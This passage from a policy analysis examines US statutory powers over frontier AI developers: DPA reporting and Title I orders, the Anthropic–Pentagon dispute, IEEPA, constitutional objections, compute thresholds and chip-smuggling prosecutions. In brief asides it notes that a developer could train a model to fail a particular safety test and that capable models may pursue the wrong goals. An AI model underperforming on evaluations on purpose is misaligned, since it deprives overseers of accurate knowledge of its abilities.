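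Supporters of quarterly reports can point to much of this wording. A duty to keep records continues over time, and a president who may act "by regulation" can presumably write a standing rule. "Any person" includes companies that have never sold anything to the military. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Act's broad definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that could break into a power company's computers plausibly falls within that definition.

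Opponents reply that the information must serve some purpose in the Act, which is meant to help the government get the goods and services it needs for defence. Officials must also define the purpose of an investigation in advance and establish that no adequate data already exist, according to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*. These requirements suit a study with a definite end. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities about what holds back 3D printing in the defence industry, Newsroom America reported. A quarterly filing with no end date looks more like supervision than a study of this kind.

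Under either reading, the answer depends on the question. If BIS asks the Texan company how many H200s it owns and how quickly it could switch them to military work, that is an ordinary question about industrial capacity. The date of the next training run is also relevant, because it affects how much capacity is free. So is the protection of model weights, since an enemy could steal from a supplier or sabotage it.

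Asking whether the company's model helped a novice grow a dangerous virus is harder to justify, because the answer measures the danger of the product rather than the company's ability to supply it. BIS argued in 2024 that the government must prepare for adversaries who use such models. But by that reasoning the government could demand quarterly safety tests from the makers of fertiliser, drones and encryption software, and it is difficult to believe that Congress meant a survey power to extend that far.

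The quarterly schedule is therefore probably easier to defend than some of the questions. AI capacity changes quickly, so BIS can argue that a continuing study needs regular updates. It could also ask about test results if it asked only about faults that matter to a military buyer, but it would then miss much of what safety advocates want to know. No court appears to have ruled on any of this.

Some critics think the Act is too broad. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls Biden's use of the Act for AI an overreach that Congress should revisit. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for mobilising industry in wartime into a general tool of economic intervention. These are good reasons to amend the Act, but they don't show that Biden broke it. A law that presidents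 can apply this broadly may well cover a questionnaire.

### What Title I could force a company to do

Title I of the DPA goes much further than the survey power. It lets the president make a company accept a government contract and perform it before other work. The government does this by putting a priority rating and delivery date on an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

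The Trump administration threatened to use the DPA against an AI developer in February 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a Friday deadline to allow unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* reports that officials also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the DPA and use its products without its approval. Some experts called such a use of the DPA unprecedented.

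According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) was an enormous escalation from Biden's use of it, because Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, while Biden had only collected information. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, according to the same analysis, but it did not make every demand lawful. The Pentagon could have demanded at least three different things.

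The federal government could have asked Anthropic for the same Claude that other customers bought, and asked to receive it before they did. This is close to the purpose of Title I of the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic would have had little ground to refuse.

The Pentagon could have asked for the same model without the contractual limits on its use. The regulations generally let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that "regular terms of sale" covers matters such as price and payment, and that the statute requires only that a company be capable of doing the work.

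The government could instead have demanded a version of Claude retrained to stop refusing certain requests. Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position to refuse that demand, because a supplier may also reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A steel mill that sells plate, for example, can't normally be forced to invent a new alloy. Excerpts from the same analysis in Reason (2026) similarly argue that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI guardrails.

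The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label instead, so the dispute produced no ruling on Title I. The two threats would have been hard to defend together, because the government would have had to argue that Claude was so important to national defense that Anthropic must supply it, and also so risky that military suppliers should avoid it.

All three demands would have made a company do more work. Someone worried about a dangerous model wants the company to do less, and Title I offers only indirect ways to achieve that. The Pentagon could place a rated order for six months' use of all 16,000 of the Texan company's chips, which would leave none for its training run. That might work against a company that rents out computing power, but a company that uses its chips only for its own research could reply that it doesn't sell that service.

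Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the regulations, an allocation order can require a company to refrain from certain actions, or set the maximum amount of a resource that it may use for a particular purpose. In principle, this could support a cap on training compute. But the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

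In a war, a president could perhaps make that finding about advanced chips and send them to military users. But if officials ordered the Texan company to stop training and then left its chips idle, the claim of scarcity would look like a pretext. The government might also get early access to a model by placing a rated order for testing time under Title I, but Title I would not let the testers forbid the model's release.

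### An Act with six days left

Most of the DPA expires on 11 December 2026. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five or six years, but the three latest extensions have each lasted less than a year:

| Period | Status of the expiring provisions |
|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended by a spending law |
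| To 30 September 2026 | Extended by the annual defence law |
| To 11 December 2026 | Extended by another spending law |

The latest DPA extension is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The House cleared the spending bill containing it by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Government funding and the DPA expire on the same date. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap, though senators expected one lasting until February or March. A new stopgap would extend the DPA only if Congress included a similar sentence in it.

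The four permanent parts of the Act limit wage and price controls, protect companies that obey orders under the Act, allow voluntary agreements between companies, and let the government review foreign investments. Section 705 is not one of them. If the rest of the Act lapsed, officials could still help AI developers reach a joint safety agreement, but none of the four parts would let them demand a report.

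However, section 705 has its own time limit, which lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act lapses on 11 December, BIS could claim the power until 11 December 2028. The two provisions are hard to reconcile. The most natural reading is that officials may finish studies they began before the lapse and enforce duties they had already imposed. A new reporting duty would be much riskier, because the reports must help to administer the Act, and little of it would remain in force.

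This matters because quarterly reports would fall due whether or not Congress had acted. If BIS had finished its 2024 rule, the reports due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen during that autumn's lapse. A developer could have withheld its report and argued that the duty had ended, while BIS relied on the two extra years. The same argument might arise again when the next reports would be due, on 15 January 2027.

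The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would provide a longer renewal, extending the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by August. A June amendment with much the same text, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), appears to be an attempt to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

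H.R. 7688 would change most of the powers discussed here:

- The president could give contracts priority or allocate resources only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
- Controls on the civilian distribution of a material would last a year at most, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.
- The survey power would cover information that is "necessary", without the words "or appropriate, in his discretion".
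- The maximum fine for refusing to answer would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- Anyone challenging an action under the Act would have to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The first change is milder than it looks, because presidents declare national emergencies freely and dozens are usually in force. The larger fine would still be less than a thousandth of the $140 million it would cost to rent the Texan company's chips for its training run. The narrower survey power matters more. BIS could still survey owners to count clusters, because it can hardly count them any other way. But it would have to show that it needed each safety-test result, whereas today it can say that the result is appropriate to a study. The bill would also create a subcommittee, with no power over developers, to analyse how technologies such as AI affect national defense.

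### Emergency powers need a foreigner

If the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed, a president might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for the proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. IEEPA has no expiry date and carries much heavier penalties than the DPA. But it requires a threat largely from abroad and a foreign interest in whatever the president regulates, and a domestic developer's training run would rarely involve both.

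A president could try to meet the first requirement by declaring that Chinese spies threaten to steal American model weights. The second is harder to meet, because no foreigner has an interest in the Texan company's training run if its owners, staff and customers are American and it has paid for its chips. Even if the chips were made in Taiwan, the manufacturer's interest ended with the sale. A Norwegian pension fund with 2 per cent of the shares would give government lawyers an argument, but using that stake to regulate the whole company would stretch the law very far. IEEPA's power to demand records has the same limit.

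Congress also excluded "information or informational materials", in any format or medium, from IEEPA. A president can't use the Act to stop Americans from importing or exporting books, films, news and similar material, apart from some items already under export controls. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

The exemption could protect a company that wanted to publish its model's weights for anyone in the world to download. The government would reply that weights are working software, not something people read. The government would have a better argument about a chatbot's answers, even though they look more like ordinary writing. The Treasury generally applies the exemption only to material that already exists at the time of the deal, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. No court seems to have decided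 how the exemption applies to either weights or answers.

### Objections that go beyond the three statutes

Even if a statute authorizes a reporting requirement, a developer could argue that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Courts usually accept requirements to report plain facts, such as those in tax returns and accident reports, and the number of operations in a training run is a similar kind of fact. A confidential report to BIS is also less intrusive than a statement the company must publish.

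The objection is stronger when officials ask for opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer might similarly argue that asking whether its model poses a "serious risk" to society demands an opinion on a disputed subject. BIS could avoid most of this objection by asking which tests a company ran and for the scores.

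Licences are harder to defend, because courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker because nobody can read their billions of numbers for meaning, though researchers do publish them so that others can study the model. A licence to run a large cluster would be much safer legally than a licence to publish weights, because running machines is conduct rather than speech.

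Another objection is the *major questions doctrine*. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. This objection is weak against a survey of a handful of companies, but it would be very strong against a federal licence for every frontier model, since that would let officials decide what one of the country's largest industries may build.

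*Learning Resources v. Trump* weakens an argument government lawyers might make, that the major questions doctrine carries less weight in national security because Congress often gives presidents broad powers there on purpose. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, even though it lets a president "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Both groups would probably resist a president's claim that the word "allocate" authorises a licensing system.

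Until 2024, judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges would now decide for themselves whether BIS can include tests for biological weapons in a study of industrial capacity. But the Court also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, and mentioned "appropriate" as a word that does so. Section 705 currently contains that word. H.R. 7688 would delete it, which might limit AI reporting more than anything else in the bill.

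A developer could at least challenge a DPA reporting rule in court as unreasonable. The DPA exempts its regulations from the usual rulemaking procedures, but not from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act that allow judicial review. Anthropic's customers could not challenge the June 2026 export order as unreasonable.

### What only Congress can supply

A president who wanted to license training runs would need a new statute. None of the three existing statutes makes it illegal for an American company to train a model without permission, and the Supreme Court has been firm that presidents cannot fill such gaps themselves. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Court ruled against him because Congress had not given him that power, even though the army needed steel for the Korean War. By contrast, a law plainly requires companies to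 get federal approval before selling new medicines.

Congress would also have to set fines large enough to matter to a frontier developer and create a reporting duty that doesn't depend on military needs. It could do the second quite easily by adding a sentence to section 705 stating that industry studies may include the training plans and safety tests of frontier models. That would settle most of the argument about what BIS may ask. H.R. 7688 already rewrites section 705 but doesn't include such a sentence.

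## Whether training compute picks out the right developers

Congress would also have to decide which developers a new statute should cover. Most proposals since 2023 have used training compute, and three states have enacted a threshold of 10^26 operations. Supporters think compute is an easy way to find the few models worth examining closely, though they don't think a model becomes dangerous at exactly that threshold. Critics reply that the link between compute and danger is weak and getting weaker.

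### Why compute makes a useful first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute to estimate risk by pointing to a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute usually predict text more accurately. Models that predict text better tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. These correlations are all imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

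They still prefer training compute, largely because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's knowledge of pathogens until the model exists. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

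Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test result. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but it can train a model to fail a particular test. Governments could use cloud companies' records to confirm how much compute a developer used, but they have not yet done so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American and European rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

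Ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would determine what safeguards a model needs. They compare this to how the Environmental Protection Agency first checks a contaminant's concentration and does a full risk assessment only if it is high.

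Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so officials should watch those models.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questions whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy summary of her essay, recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting operations.

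Much of her case depends on how quickly better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. It found yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the researchers had few examples and consider the method unreliable.

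For a threshold, the most relevant rate is how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing ability. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates this from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the least compute any model had used to reach that score by a given date, then fits a line to the results. The median line falls 16-fold a year and a weighted average falls about 60-fold, but the individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. One critic replied that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, which would make the fall look faster than it is.

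Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates. Its best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Suppose a developer needs 5 × 10^26 operations today to train a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. That is about the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026. The number of years until somebody can train such a model with fewer than 10^26 operations is the logarithm of 5 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If it falls 10-fold a year, this takes 0.7 years. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier examples.

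| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the ability needs less than 10^26 operations | Operations needed after three years | Cost of renting the chips for that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 28 months | 6 × 10^25 | $87 million |
| 3-fold | 18 months | 2 × 10^25 | $26 million |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 5 × 10^23 | $700,000 |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 4 × 10^21 | $5,600 |

In the bottom row, a single H100 could do the training in about four months. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based regulation would probably become infeasible if progress went that far.

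The lower rows may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help large training runs much more than small ones. If this is right, a developer with a small budget gets much less than the average improvement. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks better data also explains a large part of the progress, and good data can help small developers too.

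Even at 10-fold a year, the threshold would be useful in this example. The first developer to reach the ability would be above the threshold, and officials who learned of it would have about eight months before others could reproduce it with less compute than the threshold. They could use that time to warn the companies that make DNA to order. The threshold could not stop the ability from spreading afterwards.

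### Compute outside the count

Distillation can reduce training compute even more than better algorithms can. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled language model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the original training compute. If the same company trains both models, officials at least know about the teacher. The gap is larger when a second company trains a student on the teacher's answers and never approaches the threshold.

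The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but it also lets regulators classify a model by its capabilities. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* suggests that classifying by capability could stop a developer from avoiding the rules by distilling a model to just under the threshold. The three American state laws do not provide for classification by capability.

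Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to define. A model attempts many problems and learns from graded results, usually after the main training run. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the main run, because later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest language-model case they knew of. That advice is now outdated because reasoning models depend heavily on later training, so the states were right to count it. Regulators should also specify whether to count the operations used to generate the model's attempts, since these can be a large share of the computation.

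No existing threshold covers the compute used to run a finished model. A reasoning model can run for minutes or hours on a single question, and its answers often improve with more time. Two companies might have copies of the same model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. If one runs it for five seconds per question and the other runs a thousand copies for a week to find flaws in banking software, the second company is far more dangerous, but the training count is the same for both. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the main threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to this kind of use.

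A cluster threshold would cover part of this gap, because running thousands of copies also takes many chips. But the gap is growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### How many models are above the lines

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. Only two were above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26.

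Where possible, Epoch AI calculated compute from a model's size and data or from the chips and time used to train it. For many models, it had to estimate compute from benchmark scores instead. When the researchers tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 could easily be on the wrong side of the threshold. Another 22 models might have belonged on the list.

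Some leading models of that time may have been below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, with low precision, and gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, is a clearer case, at about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. It scored 65.9 on the benchmark index described above, while Grok 3 had scored under 50 seven months earlier with about 120 times as much compute. Some of that difference comes from reasoning and perhaps from tuning to the benchmarks, but a 10^26 threshold clearly misses very capable models.

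More recent evidence is less direct. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks and matched the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. The comparison did not cover training compute, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 is below the compute threshold.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It estimated the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as in the past. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025)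 instead projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes. It projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

Such forecasts are getting harder to check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that compute in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, yet the largest known run in September 2026 was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025. One reason may be that developers moved compute away from the main training run after disappointing results. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* discusses this shift in connection with GPT-4.5. Another reason is probably that companies no longer publish the figures. If so, outside counts will increasingly miss the largest models, and mandatory reports would tell officials more than they would have in 2024.

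### How many clusters are above the line

The number of large clusters has risen much faster. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them, and converts different chips into an equivalent number of H100s. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic. By Epoch AI's estimates, three sites were at least that large in June 2025, and 25 were a year later. Of those 25, 23 are in the United States, and eight companies own them. If officials counted in 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be roughly 34.

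A legal count could be lower, because Epoch AI treats nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre even if fast links don't connect them. Even so, a cluster rule that seemed to apply to almost nobody in 2024 would now cover most of the large American cloud companies, though it would still burden few owners, all of them rich.

Reaching 10^26 operations also means less than it did. The largest site in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation it could perform 10^26 operations in two days, while a cluster exactly at the cluster threshold would take a month. Quarterly reports were already slow for the smaller cluster, and Colossus 2 could finish more than 40 such runs between filings.

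### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise training thresholds or cope with a large number of models, while *The Closing Window* concludes that they will have to lower the thresholds. Both conclusions make sense, because they concern different dangers. Regulators who want early warning of new abilities should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, but to control a known ability, such as help with making a virus, they have to lower it as the compute needed for that ability falls.

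Lowering the threshold to match this progress soon becomes impractical. At 10-fold progress, the threshold for the virus example would have to be 5 × 10^23 operations after three years. About a hundred H100s could finish a training run of that size in five months, and many companies and universities own that many chips.

A threshold meant to give early warning could move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would add 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations, half the current American one. But a developer can't know how much compute its rivals have secretly used, so the government would have to collect the figures and announce the new threshold each year.

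Officials may otherwise act slowly, as they have in Europe. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 10^25 threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass within months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

### Splitting the work across sites or companies

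New methods let separate sites train the same model while exchanging data less often, so a developer may not need one enormous cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether this would let developers avoid the rules.

Suppose a company has ten sites with 16,000 H100s each, joined by links too slow to make them one cluster under BIS's 2024 proposal. It would have no cluster to report despite having 160,000 chips, but it would still have to report a training run above 10^26 operations, because that requirement doesn't depend on where the chips are. Splitting the chips among sites therefore helps only a company that is also willing to lie about the run, and it removes the cluster report that might have exposed the lie.

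Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration of clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory. A memory threshold helps because many distributed training methods require every site to hold its own copy of the model.

This is not the most worrying kind of evasion at the present threshold, because the ten sites would contain about $4 billion worth of chips, and the supplier, the lenders and the power companies would all know about them. This kind of evasion would become much more serious if the government lowered the threshold to a level that a hundred chips could reach.

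A developer could also stop below the threshold and sell the weights to another company, which continues the training. To close this loophole, a law would have to count earlier owners' training compute toward the model's total and require sellers to disclose that amount to buyers.

### Judging the company or the model's abilities

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Spending and revenue are easy to measure because companies already keep accounts. A duty triggered by a company's total spending on AI research could apply to everything the company does, including its distilled models, its internal systems and how it runs them. It also wouldn't require anyone to decide which computing operations belonged to which model.

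But tests based on a company's research spending or revenue miss efficient newcomers. If a law covered only developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, the Texan company could complete its $140 million training run and stay far below that limit. A small company that distilled a rival's model would be even further below it. A company near the limit could also relabel some research as customer service to stay under it. A revenue test is worse, since it would also miss a well-funded company with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence.

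Capability tests measure danger most directly. Under the June 2026 executive order, for example, a model's hacking ability determines whether it is covered. Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are a better guide to risk, but note that tests are harder to carry out and can't be done before training. Somebody also has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test. Officials can't test them all, and a developer that decides for itself has a reason not to test.

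A combination would work better than any of these triggers alone. Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations could run a short set of standard tests, and those whose models scored highly would take on the heavier duties. The regulator could also order tests of a smaller model if its public results or number of users raised concern. Specialised biology models would need a lower threshold of their own, because Epoch AI found none above even 10^25 operations.

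### Which duties can rest on a rough filter

Heim and Koessler suggest pairing crude measures with light, reversible duties, and more precise measures with strict ones. By that standard, compute is good enough for deciding who must report. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some staff time. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which is sceptical of thresholds in general, accepts that they were fine for getting a few leading companies to talk to the government.

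Compute is also a reasonable basis for customer checks, because a cloud provider can measure it and usually can't measure anything more closely tied to the danger. It is similarly reasonable for the state disclosure laws, though they would be stronger if officials could add a capable model that falls below the compute threshold.

Compute is a much weaker basis for refusing permission. A licence for training runs could reasonably set conditions such as pauses for testing, but an official who refused a run because of its size alone would often be stopping something harmless. Gladstone AI's proposal to outlaw training above a fixed level of compute has the same flaw. A release licence is easier to defend, because compute would determine only who has to apply, and officials would decide each application on test results. Advocates who want to slow all frontier AI development can defend a cap on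 compute without claiming that compute measures danger, although better algorithms would let capabilities keep rising under the cap.

Uncertainty about thresholds is a much stronger argument against licences than against a quarterly form, where a wrong guess does little harm. Opponents of federal duties have a better argument: dangerous abilities may spread to models below any practical threshold within a year or two, so the government would do more good by helping hospitals, banks and software companies defend themselves. But officials would still need to learn of a new ability early enough to organise that defence, and the first developer to reach it will probably have used enough compute to exceed the threshold.

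## Whether the domestic exemption weakens the controls on foreign buyers

Domestic purchases far below the thresholds proposed for developers can still weaken the export controls. A smuggler can set up a company in Texas, buy a few hundred chips without a licence and ship them to China labelled as something else. Chaudhry's proposed national registry of chips, with identity checks on domestic buyers, would make this harder. Some advocates of domestic duties also argue that other governments will refuse limits the United States doesn't apply to its own companies.

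### A Texas company with a customer in Shenzhen

The best-documented smuggling case is Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used a shell company called Hao Global to buy Nvidia chips from Lenovo. He initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, according to The Wire China, which examined the court records.

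In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 circuit boards, each holding up to eight H100s, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina the next month, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo called the deal a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had lied.

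Hsu named a user in Thailand for a $55.6 million order of 2,400 chips in January 2025. BIS agents stopped the first shipment in Atlanta. The smugglers then moved to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In May, someone told BIS about chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents quietly removed them. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips, so they paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled bank account.

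Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, and Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported in June that a judge had delayed the trial.

Prosecutors have brought several similar cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, that bought chips rather than real estate. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a California reseller, EarthMade Computer, allegedly bought restricted servers and gave false documents about who would use them. The table also includes two cases in which the declared buyer was a foreign company.

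| Case | Amount | Route | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including failed shipments | Singapore and Hong Kong, later Canada | Two guilty pleas; two men awaiting trial |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Four arrests in November 2025 |
| EarthMade, Los Angeles | Over $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
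| Zheng, Kelly and English, Atlanta | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | Thailand (planned) | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Super Micro employees and a broker | At least $510 million of servers | Taiwan and a South-East Asian company | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large |

### What a register would have caught

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a directory of who owns each advanced chip, with inspectors checking a random sample. If the United States had kept such a directory in October 2024, Lenovo would have entered Hao Global's name, the chips' serial numbers and the address where the buyer said it would use them. Hao Global would have had to report any later sale.

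Officials could then have asked why a company with what a US attorney later called "virtually no assets or resources" needed $10.8 million of H100s. They probably could not have stopped those chips, which left North Carolina within weeks. But an inspector who visited the declared address before January and found nothing there could have warned Lenovo against the $55.6 million order. The register would also have made the relabelled chips easier to trace, if agents had found them and could still read their serial numbers.

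The duties proposed for developers would not have produced this record. Hsu's first purchase was under 1 per cent of the cluster threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal, and even all 7,000 chips would have fallen far below it. A register meant to catch smugglers would have to start at perhaps a hundred chips, so it would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. They would have little to do, because sellers could file most of the information from their invoices. The Texan company from the earlier examples would confirm where it had installed its 16,000 chips and report any it sold.

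Sellers can also stop a suspicious order themselves. In the Atlanta case, a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and signed a certificate that they weren't going to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the seller found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through, as did a later order for 500 servers.

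Those checks took place on an order openly for export. A smuggler who claims an American user can avoid some of that scrutiny, so a duty to verify domestic buyers would make that claim less useful. Its effect would still depend on how carefully sellers checked. Hsu's false Thai user got past Lenovo too, and BIS, not Lenovo, stopped the shipment. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told The Wire China that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have done better checks.

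Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. They also say the broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). To detect such a swap, an inspector would have to switch on some of the machines and read the serial numbers stored in the chips.

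A register would be of little use without staff to review it, and BIS has lost many employees since early 2025. Grunewald suggests paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as a bipartisan bill would allow. This seems a better use of resources than a register, at least at first, because a tip exposed the New Jersey warehouse and rewards could also attract tips about smuggling abroad.

### Diversion that begins abroad

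A domestic register would do almost nothing about the largest case in the table. UNB reported that two Super Micro employees allegedly directed a South-East Asian company to order about $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which went to China. The servers came from an American company, but the declared buyer was foreign and the sale was already subject to the export rules.

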